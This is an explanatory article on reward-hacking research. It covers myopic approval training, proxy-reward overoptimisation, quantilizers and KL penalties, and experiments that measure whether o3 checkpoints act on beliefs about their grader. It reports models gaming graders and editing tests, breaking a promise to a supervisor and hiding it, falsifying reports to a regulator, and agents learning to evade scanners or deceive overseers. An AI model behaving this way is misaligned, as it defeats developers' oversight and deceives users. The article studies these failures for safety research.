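An obvious way to improve approval is to see how an action turns out before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from the agent's summary, then using the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

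Richard Ngo predicted this kind of failure in 2020. An agent might take several actions that together fool its overseer into thinking the result is excellent. If the overseer waits for the result and then approves every action that led to it, training reinforces the whole deception, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, which they expect to become roughly less safe from top to bottom.

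| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| By predicting how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| By predicting how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out good plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| By asking a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well and rate it highly |
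| By finishing the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| By letting the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| By letting the agent finish in the real world and passing the rewards back | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They think designers should often ask the overseer to predict how useful an action will be, because people can judge many plans that they couldn't devise or carry out. Someone who can't write a good program may still see why a set of tests is useful.

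Large-scale training would probably need a learned model to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, began to test this in the camera environment. Heath first confirmed the original contrast by checking data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and he doesn't claim to have repeated the full training. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes 91.5 per cent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never did so and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

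Heath then replaced perfect approval with two simple learned classifiers. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent's average true return was −0.36, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering for all 50 steps. It had probably learned very little, in which case the absence of hacking doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath acknowledges this, and notes that most of his results come from single runs. With much longer training, the agent might learn the task or find errors in the classifiers.

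### What a short horizon leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding environment, an agent could write a program that checks for each expected input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in some cases, although the penalty for long programs meant it wasn't the best strategy. They argue that single steps are easier to judge than long plans and usually do less damage.

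This argument gets weaker as agents become more capable. A superintelligent agent might need only one message to persuade its overseer of something false, and the MONA objective would reward it for doing so. In his discussion of approval, Christiano warned that if an agent searches over long sequences of actions and its overseer rates each sequence as a whole, the search may find one whose description brainwashes the overseer. Single actions leave less room for this. Christiano also wanted the overseer to be more intelligent than the process that proposes the actions, which is difficult if that process is superintelligent.

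Designers therefore have to make each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it. Farquhar and colleagues say that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

A short horizon also rules out good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been very hard to learn with MONA, because people didn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to avoid harmful plans that people can't understand. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

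Proponents of cutting the planning horizon expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents improve. If developers use ordinary training and penalise an agent whenever a scanner catches it sending out malicious software, the agent may learn to evade the scanner. Similarly, an agent punished for lying may learn to lie without being caught. A MONA agent gains nothing from disguising malicious software unless the disguise makes the action look more useful to the overseer.

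Ngo doubted that people could supply enough foresight for a capable agent. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply and then reward or penalise the result, but an overseer who gives approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it. For new and difficult tasks, Ngo expected overseers to judge actions by predicting their outcomes and how good those would be. If an overseer approved of whatever seemed likely to produce the most berries, the agent could learn to gain power as a means to berries, just as it might if it were rewarded for each berry.

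Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world for berries. He thought that small errors in a long-term reward can make catastrophic plans optimal, but that small errors in approval are unlikely to. Turner added that a dangerous plan would earn the most approval only if many separate judgements combined to favour it. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't really separate, because the overseer applies the same standard to every action.

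Shah's reply works best when the overseer can see where an action is leading. He expected to keep the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by giving the overseer other AI systems to help. Ngo had considered that case and still thought the overseer would mostly judge actions by their predicted outcomes.

When a commenter suggested that agents trained to operate computers might learn to impress their judges without completing any tasks, one of the MONA researchers expected milder problems. If the overseer wrongly approved of clicking on a restaurant's menu, it could then approve of going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many of these mistakes. His reply was about fairly weak agents, so it doesn't address the worry that a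 superintelligent agent could persuade its overseer with a single message.

### Whether a myopically trained agent still plans

Myopic training restricts which results affect the agent's updates, but it doesn't determine how the trained agent plans. A language model trained only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph. Similarly, an agent that learns to take approved steps towards distant results may develop distant goals of its own. Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training need not produce a myopic agent, especially if the agent is generally intelligent.

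Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a reasonable concern. An agent might think about its goals and design, then choose a single action that commits its future selves to a plan. Training would not reward this, but the habits of thought that earn approval might also lead the agent to do it. A commenter compared the agent at successive steps to generations of people, who each pursue their own interests but may still try to constrain later generations.

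In his report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith argues that a model is more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode if it is trained on long episodes, or on short episodes designed to induce long-term optimisation. MONA seems to fit the second description, because the agent learns from approval to take steps whose benefits come later. If so, its safety advantage over ordinary training is smaller than the theorem alone suggests.

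A shorter planning horizon doesn't always mean a lower return. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out worse later. A myopic agent could similarly set up a multi-step hack by accident, if each step happened to look good on its own. They think this is much less likely than finding a hack through deliberate search, but they can't rule it out.

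Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training probably won't make an agent think myopically, and he didn't count myopic thinking among the main benefits of such training. He defended myopic training as a way to avoid rewarding catastrophic plans, and the MONA experiments test that narrower claim. An agent with its own long-term goals could behave well throughout a two-step coding or loan task, so the experiments would be unlikely to reveal such goals.

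## How errors in the reward grow with optimisation, and the case for optimising less

Designers could have an agent optimise less hard instead of shortening its horizon. Whether they need to depends on whether a nearly right reward gives nearly right behaviour at the optimum, and the views described so far differ on this.

In one sense, a nearly correct reward does lead to nearly optimal behaviour. If the return under the proxy reward is within ε of the return under the true reward for every policy, then the policy that is best under the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε. This is because the proxy return can be at most ε too high for the chosen policy and at most ε too low for the truly best one. For example, if the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01 at any step, even a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.02 per step on average.

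It is difficult to ensure that a proxy is accurate for every policy, because designers check it on behaviour they have seen, whereas a strong optimiser finds the policies that the proxy overrates most. An error that looks small can also be large compared with what the agent can achieve. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, the proxy was wrong by 4.9 at the instrumental goal. This error is small next to the reward of 100 at the terminal goal, but it is five times the best possible average reward per step.

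### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how an agent optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if an agent can switch from one policy to another in a way that raises its proxy return and lowers its true return.

In their example, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the person would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply decides which rooms to clean, because whenever this proxy ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set contains at least as many rooms.

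Ignoring differences in importance can be safe too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards them equally is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, and the proxy still gives those two the higher reward.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, earns 0.5 on average, and cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing. The person would prefer the kitchen, because it is worth 1 to them and the half chance of a clean attic is worth 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, a pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same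 return.

The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between two policies at the start. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. The agent can mix these two policies, and by varying the probabilities it can reach every return in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as some mixture under the true reward, and as some mixture under the proxy. If these two mixtures differed, one halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair would be hackable. For each π, the two mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

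The theorem still holds if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. But if the agent has to choose from a finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, there are always safe proxies that differ from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to everything people care about.

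But a proxy can be hackable even if a perfect optimiser of it would do exactly what the person wants. Suppose a proxy gives 4 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen. It is hackable because it ranks the attic above the other two rooms together, but its optimal policy is still to clean all three. One wrongly ranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues say that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They give the example of a robot whose proxy would undervalue solving climate change, but which is very unlikely to solve it while learning to wash dishes.

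### Where the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how optimising a proxy can first help and then harm. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The paper treats policies as points in a flat-sided shape, as Marklund and colleagues do with their triangle. A policy's coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. Any reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return under that reward function increases as its point moves that way.

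Suppose the warehouse robot divides its time between carrying fragile parcels, carrying sturdy ones and standing idle. The true rewards per step are 3, 2 and 0, but the proxy swaps the first two, giving 2, 3 and 0. The robot starts by dividing its time equally, and always adjusts the division in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Point on the path | Fragile | Sturdy | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
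|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No idle time left | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Proxy's optimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first the robot mostly gives up idle time, which raises both rewards. Once it has no idle time left, it is at an edge of the set of possible policies and can raise the proxy only by moving along that edge. It does this by swapping fragile parcels for sturdy ones, which lowers the true reward. More generally, if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of the path raises the true reward. After each later change of direction at an edge or face, the true reward may fall.

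Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer supplies an angle θ, the largest angle by which the proxy reward's direction might differ from the true reward's. As optimisation proceeds, each unit of distance brings a smaller gain in proxy reward. The agent should stop when that gain falls below sin θ times what it would be if the agent could move straight in the proxy's direction. Past that point, the agent would do worse on at least one reward function within θ of the proxy.

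In the example, moving straight in the proxy's direction gains 2.16 per unit of distance, and moving along the edge gains 0.71. The ratio is 0.33, which is the sine of about 19 degrees. The true reward is 38 degrees from the proxy, so with any correct bound on that angle, the robot stops at the edge, where the true reward is 2.40. The best policy would get 3, but the robot can't find it with this proxy. If the proxy had been exactly right and the designer had still allowed for 38 degrees, the robot would have lost 0.40 of reward by stopping, with no benefit.

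To find out how common the downturn is, Karwowski and colleagues generated random pairs of rewards in small grids, trees and random environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, and the fall was less severe for myopic agents. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

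The rule only guarantees an improvement on the starting policy, so that policy must already be acceptable. The guarantee also depends entirely on the designer's estimate of θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than estimated, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. A designer might estimate θ by having experts evaluate some behaviour, but this would have to include the kinds of behaviour that matter at the optimum.

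### Measurements from 2022

Tests on weaker agents may give no warning of a downturn. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example when trading off commuting time against the acceleration that causes carbon emissions. Others measured a concept by the wrong quantity, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. They also found four *phase transitions*, in which behaviour changed suddenly as the agent's capacity increased.

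*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports smoother curves in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

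They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original one by the *KL divergence*. To calculate this, take each answer the new policy gives, ask how many times more likely it is than under the old policy, and average the logarithms. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

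R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, with separate values for the two methods. A curve they had chosen using values of n up to 1,000 also predicted the results up to 60,000.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

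Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. As the proxy rises, the true reward would then keep rising, on average by half as much. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

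"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against extrapolating its curves to much stronger systems. The models it tested weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy reward deliberately, and a system that could do so might not follow the same curves. The experiments also use a gold reward model in place of human judges and treat its scores as correct, so they don't cover answers that only look good to a human.

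### What newer work confirms and revises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, and correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the fall.

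The designer can respond by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, Gao and colleagues' curve implies βd log k more true reward than a single round would give. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

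Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the designer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of at most K from the base policy, the expected gain in true reward is at most

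σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. With p = 0.01, the limit is 2.5σ for a thousand comparisons, 4.5σ for a million and 5.8σ for a billion. A more intelligent optimiser can't exceed it, because what it lacks is information about what people want.

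Designers can also use the limit to decide how far to optimise. Each thousandfold increase in data justifies raising K by only about 7, and raising it further risks over-optimisation with no prospect of further gain. The limit may be too pessimistic for real preferences, because in the model the designer learns nothing about one answer from judgements about others.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from Qwen3, a more recent model family. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward was very nearly a constant plus a multiple of √log M. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted about equally well. They selected from answers that the base policy had already written, so they haven't shown that the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

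Their proofs also show that optimising a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward if the proxy equals the average true reward given all the comparisons. If the data contain nothing about an unfamiliar answer, this proxy gives it an average score, so the optimiser has no reason to seek it out. Ordinary reward models lack this guarantee. The result supports the view that agents should treat a stated reward as evidence, though computing the average requires correct assumptions about what people might want.

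Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a more accurate reward model is often no safer to optimise. They studied *generative* reward models, which are language models that read two answers and write a verdict. Some gave only the verdict, while others reasoned first. The task was to write short stories, and the gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for stories.

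On a fixed set of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, the difference was larger than the estimated statistical error. One reasoning judge trained a better story-writing model when it agreed with the gold model 79.2 per cent of the time than it did after further training raised its agreement to 82.3 per cent. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories doesn't measure how well it judges the new stories that optimisation produces.

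The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model is a learned judge that gives only verdicts, and it may favour the same kinds of writing as the other verdict-only judges. Another language model compared the best stories from two of the settings and preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, too close to even to confirm the result. In one of these settings, 94 per cent of the verdict-only side's stories opened with the same line, so the gold model can evidently give high scores to stories that few readers would want in bulk.

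For a superintelligent optimiser, the most relevant question is whether over-optimisation gets worse as the policy becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of research on the effects of scale, still reports this effect for only those two sizes.

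Raychev and colleagues tested policies of four sizes. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies were still near their peak when training ended after about 460 steps. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320. The one with 8 billion peaked around step 130, though its peak was the highest. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because Gao and colleagues measured distance rather than steps, and a larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps. But a designer who reuses a smaller model's stopping point could stop much too late. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better and showed no such early decline.

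### Quantilizers

In a paper on *quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor proposed limiting optimisation directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, quotes her example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose whichever plan made the most money. A quantilizer instead starts from a *base policy*, such as the plans human traders would come up with. It ranks these plans by expected profit and picks one at random from the top share q, keeping their relative probabilities under the base policy.

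With q = 0.01, the agent chooses among the best 1 per cent of plans. Each of those becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. In general, if D(a) is the base policy's probability of plan a and Q(a) the quantilizer's, then Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative and which the designer need not know. The quantilizer's expected harm is

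Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

so it is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If human traders cause a crash with one plan in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the profit ranking puts every crash at the very top. But if human traders caused a crash with one plan in a hundred, the bound would be 100 per cent and the guarantee would be empty.

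Optimising less reduces performance. The table gives plan quality in standard deviations above the base policy's average, assuming that the quality of the base policy's plans is normally distributed and that the ranking is accurate.

| q | Expected harm, at most | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × base policy | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 × base policy | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 × base policy | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 × base policy | 3.37 |
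| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 × base policy | 4.95 |

Each tenfold reduction in q makes the guarantee ten times weaker and improves quality by less than the one before. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably. The bound would then allow a billion times the harm of the base policy. A quantilizer can therefore improve greatly on ordinary human plans, but it isn't a safe way to get plans that people would almost never produce.

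Long tasks also make it risky to quantilize each action separately. With q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three actions can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the base policy, and three actions that look harmless may do serious damage together. The designer should therefore quantilize whole plans, which requires a base policy that generates whole plans and is safe over their full length. If that policy is a model trained to imitate people, the quantilizer also multiplies the harm from any mistakes in the imitation. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of making AIs risk-averse said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

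### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit, subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a base policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The best policy then reweights the base policy's answers, as in Marklund and colleagues' model of limited capability, so an answer the base policy would never give stays impossible. A weaker penalty means more optimisation pressure. This approach relies on the base policy behaving acceptably and already giving good answers a reasonable probability.

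In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but the true reward depended only on the divergence. They caution that other training settings might change this. A strong penalty can also lead to much worse results than a weak one. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths with a verdict-only judge, and the weakest gave the best stories by the gold model's rating. The true reward had not yet turned down in those runs, so a stronger penalty only held back useful learning.

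A more serious weakness is that KL divergence is an average. If the optimised policy is certain to take, at one step, an action that the base policy would take there once in a million times, the divergence rises by ln 10⁶, or about 14 nats. Over a run of 10,000 steps that is 0.0014 per step, which a designer watching the average would hardly notice. Gao and colleagues argue similarly that tiny but well-aimed changes to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

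*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x² and is unrelated to how good an answer is. The base policy then gives an answer that the proxy overrates by a million or more once in 10¹² answers. A new policy could give such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behave like the base policy. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 1,000 or more at a divergence of only 0.02. The true reward wouldn't improve, because the overrated answers are no better than average. With answers from further into the tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence.

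If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1,000 would require a divergence of at least 500,000. The penalty would outweigh the gain, and the policy would score higher by producing answers that really are good. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty weakens.

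In the heavy-tailed case, a quantilizer still limits how much more likely any single answer can become. With q = 0.01 the limit is 100 times, so the overrated answers could go from one in 10¹² to at most one in 10¹⁰, whereas the penalised policy made them a billion times as likely. Yet the quantilizer's divergence from the base policy is log 100, or 4.6, over 200 times that of the penalised policy. So a small divergence is no evidence that a policy has avoided rare disasters. The quantilizer would also gain little in this case, since most of the answers in its top 1 per cent would be there because of errors in the reward, but the bound on harm would still hold.

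Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. They point out that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so future sources of reward may well have them. A reward based on money earned could plausibly have them, because one accounting fault could be worth more than years of honest trade. A superintelligent agent would also search the tails far more thoroughly than the researchers did.

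## Whether trained systems pursue their reward

An agent that aims at reward will search for errors in its reward function, while one with other aims will exploit only the errors it happens to come across. Researchers have begun using large language models to test which kind of agent training produces. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader's preferences over those of users and developers. The results provide much less evidence about whether such a model would plan far ahead for reward.

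### Why reward hacking leaves the motive open

As with the robot that printed labels, a coding model's cheating doesn't show whether it wants reward. Changing what it believes about the grader (whatever scores its output) could show more. Suppose a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped learns that a new grader counts skipped tests as failures. It will stop if it was trying to score well and carry on if it was only following a habit.

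A model can also aim at the grader's approval without ever cheating. If the grader reliably detects bad work, good work is the best way to get its approval. Developers would notice a difference only when the grader made mistakes or nobody was grading.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates reward hacking from *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking if it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches a released model. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it only to protect some other goal. It is much broader than Turner's idea of a reward optimiser, which would choose reward without the task.

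Sometimes the motive is visible in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar test on versions of o3 from before its safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly followed a hint that would raise a number labelled "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply following any hint it was given.

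But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down, and it can also recognise such a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that sided with users because it expected the test's graders to reward that. From its answer alone, an observer would have concluded that it put users first.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

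Højmark and colleagues wanted to change what a model believed about its grader without telling it in the prompt. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

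Changing a single belief isn't enough to show whether a model pursues reward. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. It may conclude that users like comprehensions too, and write them for the users' sake. In early experiments, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law preferred comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

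They therefore gave each model two conflicting beliefs. In the documents for one copy, the grader G rewards a feature f, and another authority D, such as users, prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the documents for the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The table shows what three hypothetical models would do if f were comprehensions and D were users.

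| Model | Copy told that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops | Copy told the reverse | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own taste | 70% comprehensions | 70% | 0 points |
| Follows the grader | 95% | 15% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 15% | 95% | −80 points |

Both copies share the model's existing style preference, so it cancels out in the comparison. Both were also given equal amounts of text about comprehensions and loops, so the gap can't come from greater recent exposure to one style.

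However, a high starting rate limits how far the rate can rise in percentage points. If a model already uses comprehensions 95 per cent of the time, no belief can raise the rate by more than 5 points. For many comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting.

### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that made o3 more capable. None of them had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

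The researchers picked three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at once. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU regulation that they expected to matter least. With six pairs, three style choices and two directions, they trained 36 models from each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Each model then took 14 coding tests, giving about 300 answers per test.

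On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. The other three pairs changed little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less certain on a set of realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks combined with ethical dilemmas. The researchers can't explain why.

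Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the rise, including that the later checkpoints remembered the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule out better memory on their own, because a model equally inclined to follow users and leadership would show no gap between them, however well it remembered their preferences.

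Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned model, so chance in training could also have affected it. In an earlier check on a smaller model, the researchers repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, and the final rates ranged from 82 to 86 per cent. That range is narrow compared with gaps of 30 to 60 points, but any two samples shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more. A bigger limitation is that all four checkpoints come from one training run of one model family, and other runs may not show the same trend.

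### Two tests of honesty

Most people don't mind whether a model writes loops, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their *Broken Promises* task, the model has to promise its supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needs to finish a program, so it can finish only by breaking its promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded task completion at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

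The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per copy. The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

In both conditions, the late checkpoint usually did what it thought the grader wanted, even though it thought the leadership didn't want it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then noted that the grader usually checked whether the tests passed. The model made the promise, broke it, and didn't tell the user.

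The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded completion didn't make it less honest. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that a grader known to reward honesty could make this model honest in this situation. But the model's honesty would then depend on that belief, and it might start lying again if it came to believe nobody was checking.

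In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, the two beliefs made only a small difference to the early checkpoint but a large one to the late checkpoint. Both tests resemble scenarios in the synthetic documents, so the effect may be weaker in less familiar situations.

### Checks on models with known aims

A measure of this kind could point to the grader whichever model was tested. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

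On the other three tests, the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers think they trained this version less successfully than the others, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Training had still moved it towards users. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret, and it is better evidence if the gap changes from one version of a model to another.

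Redwood Research provided an independent check with two models it had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in comprehension rates in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already judged that training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

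The synthetic documents didn't mention editing tests, and the choice between comprehensions and loops is unrelated to editing tests. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating therefore seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general, rather than teaching them only a narrow trick. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for a sudden rise in the gap during training, which might mean that a grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend.

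The method may be less useful for future models. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the method hadn't worked. A more capable model might also detect that its belief was implanted and hide how it would otherwise behave.

### Grader awareness in other models

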